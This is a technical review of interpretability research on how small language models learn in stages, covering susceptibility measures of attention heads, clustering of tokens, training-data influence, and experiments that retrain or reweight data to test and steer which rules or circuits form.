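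The three models had one layer, one head and a width of 8; two layers, two heads and a width of 32; and four layers, four heads and a width of 64. In all three, the scores for seen and unseen strings fell together towards −14.51. The smallest model's scores then stayed close to that value. In the larger models, the scores for seen strings fell below it while unseen strings became less probable, and this split was strongest in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every sampled training string a higher probability than the unseen strings.

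Generalisation therefore began at the start of training, which is evidence against a proposal by Morris and colleagues that models first memorise until they run out of capacity. But the data strongly favours this outcome, because learning the categories saves 14.51 bits per string and memorising the whole training list saves only one more bit. In natural text, much of what a model could memorise, such as names and dates, doesn't follow from any general pattern. The team limits its conclusion to data with patterns that generalise.

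A related experiment examined what a model loses when it memorises. In the grammar, an M token comes before an N token, and a P token comes before a Q token. The team created artificial token vectors on the line between the average M vector and the average P vector. Early in training, models predicted N for vectors near the M end and Q for those near the P end, although no real token had these vectors. In a four-layer model with a width of 128, this pattern later vanished, and even the average M vector no longer led to a clear prediction of N. The model still did fairly well on unseen pairs of real tokens, so it had lost more of the structure between tokens than of its useful generalisation.

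### Categories and the climb through n-grams

Learning broad patterns first is consistent with learning short n-grams before longer ones, even though a bigram is a very local pattern. The length of an n-gram describes how much context a prediction uses, while the breadth of a category describes how finely the prediction distinguishes tokens. In the M-N-P-Q grammar, the P token alone determines the correct Q category at all three levels, so the whole progression from Q to Q₁₁ takes place within bigram statistics.

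Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott also trained ten models on each of six grammars in which Q stayed last and the other categories changed places. The models still learned the broad categories first. In the order P, N, M, Q, the M token shows only that a Q token comes next, the N token two places back determines the middle-level category, and the P token three places back determines the smallest category. In this order, moving from broad to narrow categories also means using longer contexts.

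The experiment with seen and unseen strings also fits the climb from short patterns to longer ones. The previous token almost entirely determines each token's category. But almost every sequence shorter than a full ABCDE combination occurs in the training data, so a model needs nearly the whole combination to learn which ones occurred in training. The model therefore generalises first, using short patterns, and memorises later, using five-token ones.

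None of these grammars makes the two orders conflict. A grammar could do so if a distant token determined which of two broad categories the next token belonged to, and the preceding token determined which half of that category. The n-gram account predicts that a model would learn the halves first, while an account based on abstraction predicts that it would learn the broad categories first.

The results strengthen one doubt about the n-gram comparisons, because these models moved towards bigram statistics by using categories instead of stored pairs. However, the tokens within each of the smallest categories are interchangeable, so the grammars contain no pairs like "Barack Obama" that a model has to learn individually. The results therefore can't show whether a model trained on natural text learns such pairs before or after categories like nouns and verbs.

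## Measuring how each part of a model responds to a shift in the data

Researchers need a list of token patterns to classify a head by ablation and labels to train a probe, so with either method they mostly find what they thought to look for. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to link a data pattern to part of a model without first guessing what that part does. They estimate how each attention head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some text, such as code, legal opinions or a single token in one context. They call this response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a weak field. Heads that respond similarly to the same texts may share a function.

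### Susceptibility as a covariance

The calculation uses the same local sampling of weights as the LLC. Let L be the loss on the training data and L′ the loss on the new text. For one head, let φ be the rise in L when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. If a fraction h of the training data changes to the new text, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

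where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the sampled weights and the derivative is at h = 0.

The second equality holds because adding the new text multiplies the relative probability of each set of weights by e^(−nβh(L′ − L)). Weights that have a higher loss on the new text than on the old become less probable. If those weights also have a high φ, the average φ falls and χ is negative. The covariance depends only on samples from the original distribution, so researchers don't have to retrain the model.

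For a single token in its context, its own loss ℓ takes the place of L′:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Baker and colleagues read a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, which they call expression. They read a positive value as suppression, meaning that the head makes the token less likely or favours another one. For example, suppose that four samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 nats:

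| Token | Change in its loss in the four samples | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| The head helps to predict it | 0, 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 | −0.0010 |
| The head has no effect on it | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.0005 |
| The head makes it less likely | 0, −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 | +0.0010 |

In the second row, a token that the head doesn't affect also gets a positive value, because the formula compares each token with the average token. A positive susceptibility is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless the token's own loss falls when the head gets worse.

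### Estimating the response of every head

1. Choose a head, hold the other weights fixed, and sample that head's weights near the trained model.
2. At each sample, record the overall loss and the loss on every token of interest.
3. Run a second set of chains in which all the weights can move, and record the same losses.
4. Combine the averages into an estimate for each token:

   χ̂ = −mean[φ(ℓ − L)] + mean[φ] · mean[ℓ − L]

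The last average comes from step 3, and the others come from step 2.
5. Repeat for every head. This gives a table, called the response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head.

Baker and colleagues measured how each part of a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model responds to a shift in the data. Earlier work had described this model's stages and heads. They used an nβ of 30, a γ of 300, and four chains of 100 draws. The token-level estimates for four training runs took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

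They also estimated the response to whole datasets directly, by mixing 10% of the new text into the training data. According to the theory, a dataset's average token-level value should be ten times this response. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96, so researchers can trace a head's response to a dataset back to individual tokens.

### Splitting the table into directions

With 20,000 tokens from each dataset, the response matrix is too large to read directly. Baker and colleagues put the columns on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. Each direction has a score for every token and a loading for every head. Multiplying a token's score by a head's loading gives the direction's contribution to the token's susceptibility for that head, so each direction links a group of tokens to a group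 of heads.

To find out what a direction represents, they took the tokens with the largest scores and counted how many followed each of six patterns, such as word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns. They analysed each layer separately:

| Direction | Share of variance, first and second layer | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% and 99.1% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
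| 2 | 1.8% and 0.4% | Word endings against induction patterns | Previous-token, current-token and induction heads, against all others |
| 3 | 0.7% and 0.1% | Closing brackets at one end | Mainly the three Dyck heads, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, with two others |

The second direction separates the two induction heads from the six multigram heads in the second layer. The analysis used no information about which heads were which. The same division appeared in all four training runs, although the induction heads were in different positions in each. Another analysis, of whole-dataset responses throughout training, also separated the two groups.

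It is less certain that this direction shows the induction circuit expressing induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, as Baker and colleagues conclude. Principal directions are perpendicular, so if the first gives all heads similar loadings, the second must give some heads positive loadings and others negative ones. The opposite signs are therefore partly a consequence of the method, and the real finding is which heads have which sign.

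The contrast is also a matter of degree. On patent text, susceptibilities for induction tokens shifted in the positive direction for both the multigram heads and induction head 1:6, but less for head 1:6. Taken literally, the sign rule would mean that this induction head had moved towards suppressing the pattern it completes.

The first direction may also come partly from the estimator. The last term in step 4 multiplies one number for each head by one number for each token, which produces this kind of uniform pattern. If moving all the weights changes the token losses much more than moving a single head does, this term could dominate the table. Repeating the analysis with an ordinary covariance, using only the samples from step 2, would show how much of the 95–99% remains.

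Other measures don't settle what the signs of susceptibilities mean. In the four combinations of head and dataset that Baker and colleagues compared, susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss after ablation. They were also nearly unrelated to the direct effect of a head's output weights on token scores. Baker and colleagues take the ablation result as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation can't confirm their reading of the signs.

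### Shifts towards code and legal text

Token-level values help explain why a head responds to a particular dataset. For a shift towards GitHub code, the previous-token head 0:1 had a susceptibility between −0.05 and −0.06, well below those of the other heads, while the multigram head 0:0 had one between 0.01 and 0.02. Head 0:1 did not stand out for shifts towards legal opinions or posts from the technology forum Hacker News.

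A head's response to code can largely reflect layout. Most of this head's negative response to code came from a single token, the space. Equal-sized samples contained about 43,000 spaces for code, 32,000 for legal text and 16,000 for Hacker News. The head's average susceptibility for spaces was −1.89, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. This stronger response to spaces explained a little under a third of the gap between the two heads' total negative responses.

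The most negative tokens for legal text included parts of abbreviations, such as "Sup. Ct.", and parts of words split across lines, such as "Ari-zona". Both patterns are common in court documents. The "://" in web addresses was among the most positive tokens.

A head's total response to a dataset can be small even when the dataset affects it, because positive and negative token values can cancel. For general web text, the positive and negative values for head 0:0 each added up to about 130,000 and almost cancelled. Web text makes up a large part of the training data, so adding more of it changes the mix very little.

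The same token can also have two typical susceptibility values, depending on its context. On scientific papers, head 0:0 had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary word and negative ones for "to" inside a mathematical typesetting command. Averaging by token would miss this difference.

### A map of tokens at four checkpoints

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the response matrix of the same model through training. They represented each token in context as a point defined by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted 260,000 of these points with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep neighbouring points together, and then coloured the points by pattern.

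| Step | Stage just completed | Arrangement of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1, bigrams | A long, thin cloud with little separation by pattern |
| 9,000 | Shortly after LM3, previous-token heads | Word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends, and some spacing tokens have separated from the rest |
| 17,500 | Shortly after LM4, induction heads | The cloud is thicker, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
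| 49,900 | LM5, end of training | Clear bands by pattern, with the separated spacing tokens attached again |

Researchers can also measure the thickening without the map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal direction's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The model's induction heads formed over the same period, so the map shows a change that researchers had already dated by other means.

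The separate group of spacing tokens, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin, was a new finding. Each token in the group is a space or line break that follows a run of other spacing tokens. Points farther out generally follow longer runs, one of them 665 tokens long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads.

The evidence that the model counts spaces is indirect. Another space is also easier to predict after a long run of spaces, and the susceptibilities might reflect that predictability even if the model doesn't count them. One could test this by comparing runs of different lengths after which another space is equally likely. Wang and colleagues do not explain the mechanism and leave it to future work.

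UMAP can distort distances and create false groups, so the researchers varied its main setting from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the features that appeared every time. Three other training runs also produced a spacing fin, although in two of them it never separated from the main cloud. The tokeniser probably makes the fin more prominent, because it often represents spaces as separate tokens.

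### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

A handful of directions is informative for the two-layer model because the model has few heads. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for finer groups in Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens and 32 model components.

They explain why groups should form by splitting the true next-token distribution into patterns, or modes, using singular value decomposition. The vector of susceptibilities for token y in context x is then

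χ(x, y) = Σ s(x, y) · χ(mode) − constant

where the sum runs over pairs of context and continuation patterns. The factor s depends only on the data and measures how strongly a pattern accounts for this continuation. The factor χ(mode) is the model's response to the pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar vectors, and a pattern that the model hasn't learned should not separate them.

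In a simple example, three equally common contexts end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a line break always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. The decomposition gives one pattern that all three contexts share and another that contrasts capitalised words with line breaks, on which the third context has no weight.

The real patterns of English are unknown, so Gordon and colleagues grouped the susceptibility vectors directly. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for sets with low conductance, which is the share of a set's link weight that leads outside it. Starting from a random token, the algorithm ranks nearby tokens by how often a random walk visits them and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It discards sets that include nearly the whole neighbourhood or have fewer than 20 tokens, then starts again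 from another token.

This produced 510 clusters. Some contain different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names "h", "u" and "y" after a multiplication sign. Different uses of the same token can also fall into separate clusters, such as an asterisk used for multiplication and one used for formatting, or opening and closing quotation marks.

The comparison used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active at the target token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of up to 30 sampled examples. 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

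The low rate elsewhere shows that the features are specific, but many clusters are just a single repeated token. A feature that detects an opening parenthesis could match a cluster of parentheses whether or not the cluster reflects anything beyond that token. The three layers have about 98,000 features, so it would help to know how often random sets of examples with the same tokens also match one.

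In a more informative baseline, Gordon and colleagues removed the loss from the sampling, so that random noise varied the weights equally in all directions. They found 288 clusters instead of 510. These clusters were smaller and less varied, and they didn't separate opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, although random noise alone still recovers many clusters.

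Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the 510 clusters remain clusters in larger models. In five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters' conductance was significantly below 1, while that of random sets was about 1. But tokens that look alike are likely to be neighbours in any language model, so this is only modest evidence of shared internal structure. Clustering the larger models from scratch produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder in larger models and distances become noisier with more components.

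### How training examples influence each other over time

The same covariance can describe the effect of one training example on another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on the two examples and all the weights can vary. A negative value means that giving more weight to example i would lower the loss on example j.

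Many methods assign each pair of examples one influence score for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues predicted that the influence should change as a model moves between stages. Suppose that a share π of the sampled weights belongs to the old solution and 1 − π to the new one. The covariance then contains the average covariance within each solution plus

π(1 − π) · (change in average ℓ_i) · (change in average ℓ_j)

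This extra term is largest when π is 0.5. If the new solution lowers the two losses by 0.4 and 0.2 nats, the term is 0.02 when π is 0.5 and 0.007 when π is 0.9. If one loss rises instead, the term is negative, and the influence can change sign.

One test used a small linear network that learned facts about animals and plants. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals, but later hurt when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Leaving examples out for only a short period had the largest effect when their estimated influence was at its peak, so the estimates identified when an example mattered.

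In Pythia models, the influence of induction tokens on one another began to strengthen around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then weakened. Lee and colleagues note that this timing agrees with separate work by Tigges and colleagues on when Pythia's induction circuit forms. Step 128 is approximate because Pythia's first public checkpoints are widely spaced. Opening and closing brackets, by contrast, helped each other very early in training but soon hindered each other.

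Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch and found that the influence of induction tokens rose sharply as the induction circuit formed. Giving these tokens more weight at that point sped up the formation of induction heads much more than doing so earlier. The reweighting result is stronger evidence than the match in timing because it tests a prediction about training.

### Limits of the method

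All these results depend on samples near one set of weights. Baker and colleagues say that the quality of this sampling is their main limitation and that the effect of its settings is poorly understood. Successive samples are also correlated, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent samples would. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to 3 instead of 30 and used a version of the sampler with adaptive step sizes, so the numbers from the two models aren't directly comparable.

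A susceptibility estimates only the initial slope of a response to a very small shift in the data, while training from scratch on a different mixture could lead to a different solution. The size of the slope also depends on how different the new text is from the old. A head's response to mathematics can be larger than its response to web text simply because mathematics is further from the average training document. *Patterning* tests the slopes in practice by using the response matrix to choose new training data.

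People still have to decide what the groups mean. Baker and colleagues defined six patterns in advance, including induction, and recognised the circuit from earlier work. Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model, labelled the 510 clusters, and the team reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their examples. This shows that the labels fit the text, but not that the model under study uses a separate mechanism for each theme.

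Most of the authors work at one organisation, Timaeus, and all four papers use closely related samplers. Two of the papers also study the same 3-million-parameter model as the earlier work on stages and refined LLCs. An error in the sampling could therefore affect all these results in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. The sparse autoencoders and the dating of Pythia's induction circuit come from outside the group, but neither directly tests the susceptibilities.

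Another group could test the method directly by estimating susceptibilities in models with known circuits, without being told which circuit each model contains. The small transformers trained on Markov chains would suit this test, because researchers have already traced which of their circuits memorise and which generalise. If the group could tell these circuits apart using the response matrix, that would support using it on models whose circuits are unknown.

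## Retraining on altered data to test what causes a stage

A match between a training statistic and a stage doesn't prove that one causes the other, because the statistics of natural text tend to vary together. For example, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that countries mentioned more often in a large training corpus also tend to have a larger area, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of the two. A model that correctly names the larger of two countries might have learned their areas, or it might name the one that appeared more often in its training data. Measurements on the model can suggest which explanation is right, but only retraining with different frequencies can show whether the frequencies caused the model's choices.

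### Designing the test

A convincing experiment takes several precautions:

1. State the prediction first, including which stage should disappear, shrink or move.
2. Change one statistic of the data and leave the others as they are.
3. Keep the number of training tokens the same by replacing text instead of adding it.
4. Train a control model on data with a random change of the same size.
5. Repeat every condition with several random seeds.
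6. Measure some behaviour that the change should not affect.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in altering training data. Editing a few words is precise but may have no measurable effect, while removing whole documents is more likely to have one but also changes word frequencies and topics. They also found that repeating a run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order gave slightly different results, which they attribute to spreading the computation over several GPUs. A difference between a single pair of runs may therefore not be due to the altered data.

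Their own procedure avoids training from scratch. They choose test items that a model has just learned, replace the documents it might have learned them from, and retrain from the checkpoint just before. They applied it to facts such as the capital of France in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, with five runs per condition. Replacing every document that contained both terms of a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the retrained stretch) lowered accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term removed the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

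Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact, but it isn't the only cause. Earlier parts of the training data, which Nadkarni and colleagues didn't alter, may also contribute.

### Three ways to compare two countries

Chan and colleagues used the same approach to study stages. Their models complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". France has about three times as many mentions as Brazil in the corpus, but Brazil is about fifteen times larger. Asking in both orders separates three strategies:

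| Strategy | Answer for "France and Brazil" | Answer for "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the more frequent country | France | France |
| Name the first country | France | Brazil |
| Name the larger country | Brazil | Brazil |

To find out which strategy a checkpoint follows, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices over all pairs:

p(first country) = σ(b + w₁ log(count₁/count₂) + w₂ log(area₁/area₂))

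Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, and the counts cover only the text the model has processed so far. Every pair appears in both orders, so a preference for particular countries does not affect the constant b, which captures only a preference for the first or last position.

They then removed one term at a time and recorded how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. If the regression predicts 85% of choices with all three terms and 70% without the frequency term, frequency has a drop-one accuracy of 15 points. The strategy with the highest drop-one accuracy defines the stage. This measure can understate a strategy's influence when two terms overlap, as frequency and area do, because the remaining term partly replaces the missing one. It also describes only the model's choices, not the computation behind them.

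### Changing the amount of task data

Chan and colleagues trained the models from scratch, with three seeds per condition. Each model used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 163 million parameters, and made two passes over a fixed budget of about 1.1 billion tokens. Models of this size didn't learn the task from natural text alone, so the team replaced 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the text with correct comparison sentences. These sentences mentioned countries about as unevenly as natural text does.

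| Task data | Frequency stage | Position stage | Correct-answer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, over by step 1,000 | Lasts until the end | Absent |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts until the end | Absent |
| 0.1% | Same | Short | Begins at about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Absent | Begins within the first 1,000 steps |

The amount of task data determines whether the model gets past the position stage, but has almost no effect on the frequency stage. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, a task-data share of 0.01% gives the model only about 5,000 task sentences per pass, compared with 23,220 possible pairs of countries. With so few examples, learning the countries' areas would lower the average loss very little.

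The team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. The frequency stage peaked at the first checkpoint, so its true peak may have been earlier. In the models with 1% task data, a very short position stage could also have fallen between checkpoints.

### Making every country equally common

The next experiment kept the task data at 0.1% and changed how often each country appeared. The frequencies were either Zipfian or roughly uniform, chosen separately for the natural text and the task sentences, which gave four combinations.

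| Natural text | Task sentences | Most frequent country ÷ least frequent | Frequency stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian | Zipfian | 6,800 | Strong |
| Zipfian | Uniform | 320 | Strong |
| Uniform | Zipfian | 65 | Much weaker |
| Uniform | Uniform | 11 | Nearly absent |

The correct-answer stage changed in the opposite direction. It came earliest and was strongest when both distributions were uniform, and was weakest when both were Zipfian. Comparisons of countries by economic output gave similar results.

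The exception was comparing people by birth year, where the frequency stage depended more on the task sentences, probably because the natural text rarely mentions these people. The most frequent person had 9,598 mentions, compared with 165,998 for the most frequent country, so the task sentences made up a larger share of the training text about each person. This fits the general explanation that the stage depends on the total number of mentions, but Chan and colleagues proposed the reason after seeing the result.

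This is the study's most direct evidence that a data statistic causes a stage. However, equalising the mentions also changed the topics, because the team had to select different passages, with less about American politics, for example, and more about Madagascar. They acknowledge that this could affect the results and that there is no straightforward solution. Replacing country names at random would keep the topics the same but fill the text with false statements.

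The frequency stage is probably related to the early period when language models mostly reproduce word frequencies. A model that gives common words more probability in every context will also prefer the more common country here. Chan and colleagues did not compare their models with n-gram counts, so the two stages may only look alike.

Late in training, models trained on data with uneven (Zipfian) frequencies were still more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one.

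### Comparisons left out of training

The main experiments trained and tested on the same countries, so the models could have memorised the answer for each pair. With 1% task data, each pass includes about 500,000 task sentences, or more than 20 for the average pair.

To test whether memorised pairs explain the correct-answer stage, Chan and colleagues trained another model with 1% task data but left out all sentences about a random 20% of the pairs, 4,644 in total. They tested it only on those pairs. The drop-one accuracy for area rose late in training to about the same level as for pairs in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the stage in that model.

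The model could pass this test without comparing areas. Each country in a left-out pair still appears in many other comparisons, so the model could store how often each country was the right answer and choose the one with the higher rate. This would also work on new pairs, and the rates would closely follow area. Leaving some countries out of the task sentences entirely would show whether the model can use what it learned about their size from natural text.

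### The same order in larger models

Chan and colleagues also analysed 26 public checkpoints for each of four OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text without added task sentences. On the country-area task, all four went through a frequency stage and then a position stage. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models stayed in the position stage. The 13-billion-parameter model reached the correct-answer stage after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached it after about 400 billion.

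For the largest model, the team tested nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the release years of films, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, choosing the more frequent item was the dominant strategy in 15 of these 18 cases. The 15 included eight of the nine questions about the smaller item, where that choice is usually wrong, so the model had not simply begun to learn the right answers. Some tasks later skipped a stage, but the order of the stages was largely the same.

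The smallest model's first public checkpoint comes after about 3 billion tokens, so it could miss an earlier frequency stage. To check, the team repeated the model's first 1,000 training steps. By step 200, frequency was already dominant in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, area or a similar correct value was dominant by less than 2 points. That lead is probably noise, because the model was inaccurate on both tasks even at the end of training.

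These results show that the order of stages isn't limited to small models trained on artificial tasks. They don't show that word frequencies cause this order in large models, because nobody retrained those models on altered text. Data alone also doesn't fully explain the stages, since the smaller models never reached the last one despite training on trillions of tokens of natural text.

### Calculating which data to change

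Chan and colleagues chose statistics that they expected to matter. *Patterning* describes a way to calculate a change in the data from a desired change in the model. It starts from the model's susceptibilities, which estimate how its parts respond to small shifts in the training data:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists the changes in the weight of each piece of text, dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured quantities, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. (A constant factor is left out.) Inverting the equation gives

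dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table. Many different changes in the data could have the same effect, and the pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose a quantity rises by 3 for each unit of extra weight on text A and by 4 for each unit on text B. To raise it by 1, we could add 1/4 of a unit of B, or we could add 0.12 of A and 0.16 of B, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The pseudo-inverse gives the second change because its sum of squares is smaller (0.04 rather than 0.0625). If no combination of texts can reach the target exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest match.

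The calculation is simpler when the target is one of the table's principal directions. If that direction links a pattern of heads, u, to a pattern of tokens, v, with strength s, the weights should change in proportion to v/s, so weaker links need larger changes in the data.

### Weighting induction tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4

The first experiment used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model whose second principal direction separates induction heads from most other heads. The prediction was that giving less weight to the tokens at the induction end of this direction would delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit, and that giving them more weight would speed it up.

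The researchers left the text unchanged and multiplied the loss on each token by a weight that depended on its score along the direction. Tokens scoring below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition, and tokens scoring above 0 always received 1. Between those scores, the weight changed linearly, so a token scoring −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the strongest condition. The researchers trained four models per condition. Scoring the tokens took a lot of computation, so they scored only about 4,000 steps of data and repeated it until about step 20,000.

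With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match repeated sequences more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads responded similarly.

More induction heads did not mean a better model. *Patterning* compares losses for one model per condition, and the loss on ordinary text was lowest with normal weights and highest with a weight of 0.

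The results match the prediction, but they don't show that the susceptibilities were necessary. A weight of 0 removes most of the benefit of copying, so a simple rule that finds repeated bigrams might have worked as well. The experiment also has no control in which randomly chosen tokens receive the same weights.

### Removing the benefit of copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with one billion parameters and ignored the loss on any token that completed a bigram from earlier in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. As a control, they instead ignored the loss on the same number of tokens at random positions in each context.

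At step 5,000, they tested how well the models could complete a repeated sequence of random tokens:

| Loss ignored on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tokens | 93.7% |
| Random tokens | 93.5% |
| Tokens that copying could predict | 13.3% |

The number of ignored tokens therefore can't explain the drop in copying. The model trained with copyable tokens ignored also had fewer and weaker induction heads. This complements the earlier finding that induction heads need a minimum amount of reliable repetition. Here the repetition was still in the text, but training didn't reward the model for predicting it.

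Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might support many kinds of in-context learning, because models begin to benefit more from context just as these heads form. Şahin and colleagues' experiment also tested this idea on 34 tasks where the answer has to come from memory, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, the model trained without copyable tokens scored 22.1% on average, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Both models started to learn these tasks at about the same time.

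This kind of learning thus does not require a sudden rise in induction heads. The two had seemed more closely linked because the common measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, mainly reflects copying. When the team left out positions that copying could predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement on this measure disappeared.

The main results come from one seed per condition, although the team trained two more seeds on different hardware. By the end of training, the model trained without copyable tokens still had about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on repeated random sequences, so a weaker form of the induction circuit could still contribute to the other tasks.

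### Steering between two bracket rules

The second experiment in *Patterning* used the bracket task, where models can learn either Nested, which checks that brackets are correctly nested, or Equal-Count, which only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The aim was to raise the unwanted rule's local learning coefficient (LLC) relative to the other's by changing the training strings, since the free-energy formula favours the rule with the lower LLC.

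For each string, the researchers estimated how extra weight on it would change the LLC of each solution. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudo-inverse then gives a simple rule for favouring Nested:

dh ∝ χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested)

Strings that raise the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested should get more weight. Reversing the sign favours Equal-Count.

They did not apply these weights directly. They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models, compared the three that best followed each rule, and looked for what the most extreme strings had in common. They then generated more strings of two kinds:

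- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "( ) ) )". These should raise the LLC of Nested.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least half of the string, as in ") )". These should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

The new strings replaced some of the 100,000 invalid strings in the original training set. The team trained 100 models on each of the three datasets, one for each pairing of ten random starting points with ten data orders. They then tested the models on badly nested strings with equal totals, where only Nested gives the right answer.

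| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for Nested | Rises for Nested, barely changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Rises for Equal-Count | Falls for both, and most for Nested | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The second change had the intended effect on behaviour, but by making Nested simpler instead of making Equal-Count more complex. The mean score of 0.497 reflects more models learning Nested, and individual models did not typically score about half.

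The strings themselves may explain the second result. Both kinds miss equal totals by exactly two, so they should be about equally hard for Equal-Count. They differ a lot for Nested, because an "almost nested" string breaks the nesting rule only in its last two characters, while an "almost equal" string usually breaks it in many places and gives the model more evidence to use. Both changes may therefore have worked mainly by making Nested harder or easier to learn. This explanation doesn't need the LLC, although it is compatible with the measurements.

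The experiment also lacks a control for the variety of invalid strings. The team added two copies of each "almost nested" string and four of each "almost equal" string, so the number of distinct invalid strings fell from 100,000 to about 82,000 and 52,000, respectively. Less variety could itself affect which rule a model learns. Adding copies of randomly chosen invalid strings would have tested this.

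### From small shifts to real changes

Susceptibilities apply to very small changes in the data, but setting a token's weight to 0 or replacing two-thirds of the invalid strings is a large change. *Patterning* suggests this may explain the unexpected LLC result, and notes that nobody yet knows when the approximation fails.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot responses. The theory assumes small changes, but they estimated that the changes they asked for were about as large as the quantities they wanted to change. About 5% of the calculated weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those training examples. They conclude that the theory gives only a direction for the change, and that the evidence for its usefulness at this size comes from experiment.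 They also warn that the pseudo-inverse of an estimated table can be inaccurate even when the estimates are good.

The argument from LLCs to learned rules also depends on gradient training favouring the same solutions as Bayesian inference. *Patterning* treats this as a hypothesis with some support and presents its own results as further evidence. That evidence is limited, because training could also favour a rule that is easier to learn for reasons unrelated to free energy.

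Changing one pattern can affect others. When induction tokens had a weight of 0, the model's responses to word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets also changed. In a simpler experiment, the researchers shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space. This largely broke up the "spacing fin", a group of tokens that the original model arranged by how many spaces came before them. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a similar fin for brackets. These results support a causal link between runs in the data and the fins, but both changes to the data also altered the model's response to numbers.

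The computation required makes such experiments harder to repeat. Calculating the weights for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the small model once. *Patterning* suggests training a second model to predict the susceptibilities instead of measuring each one.

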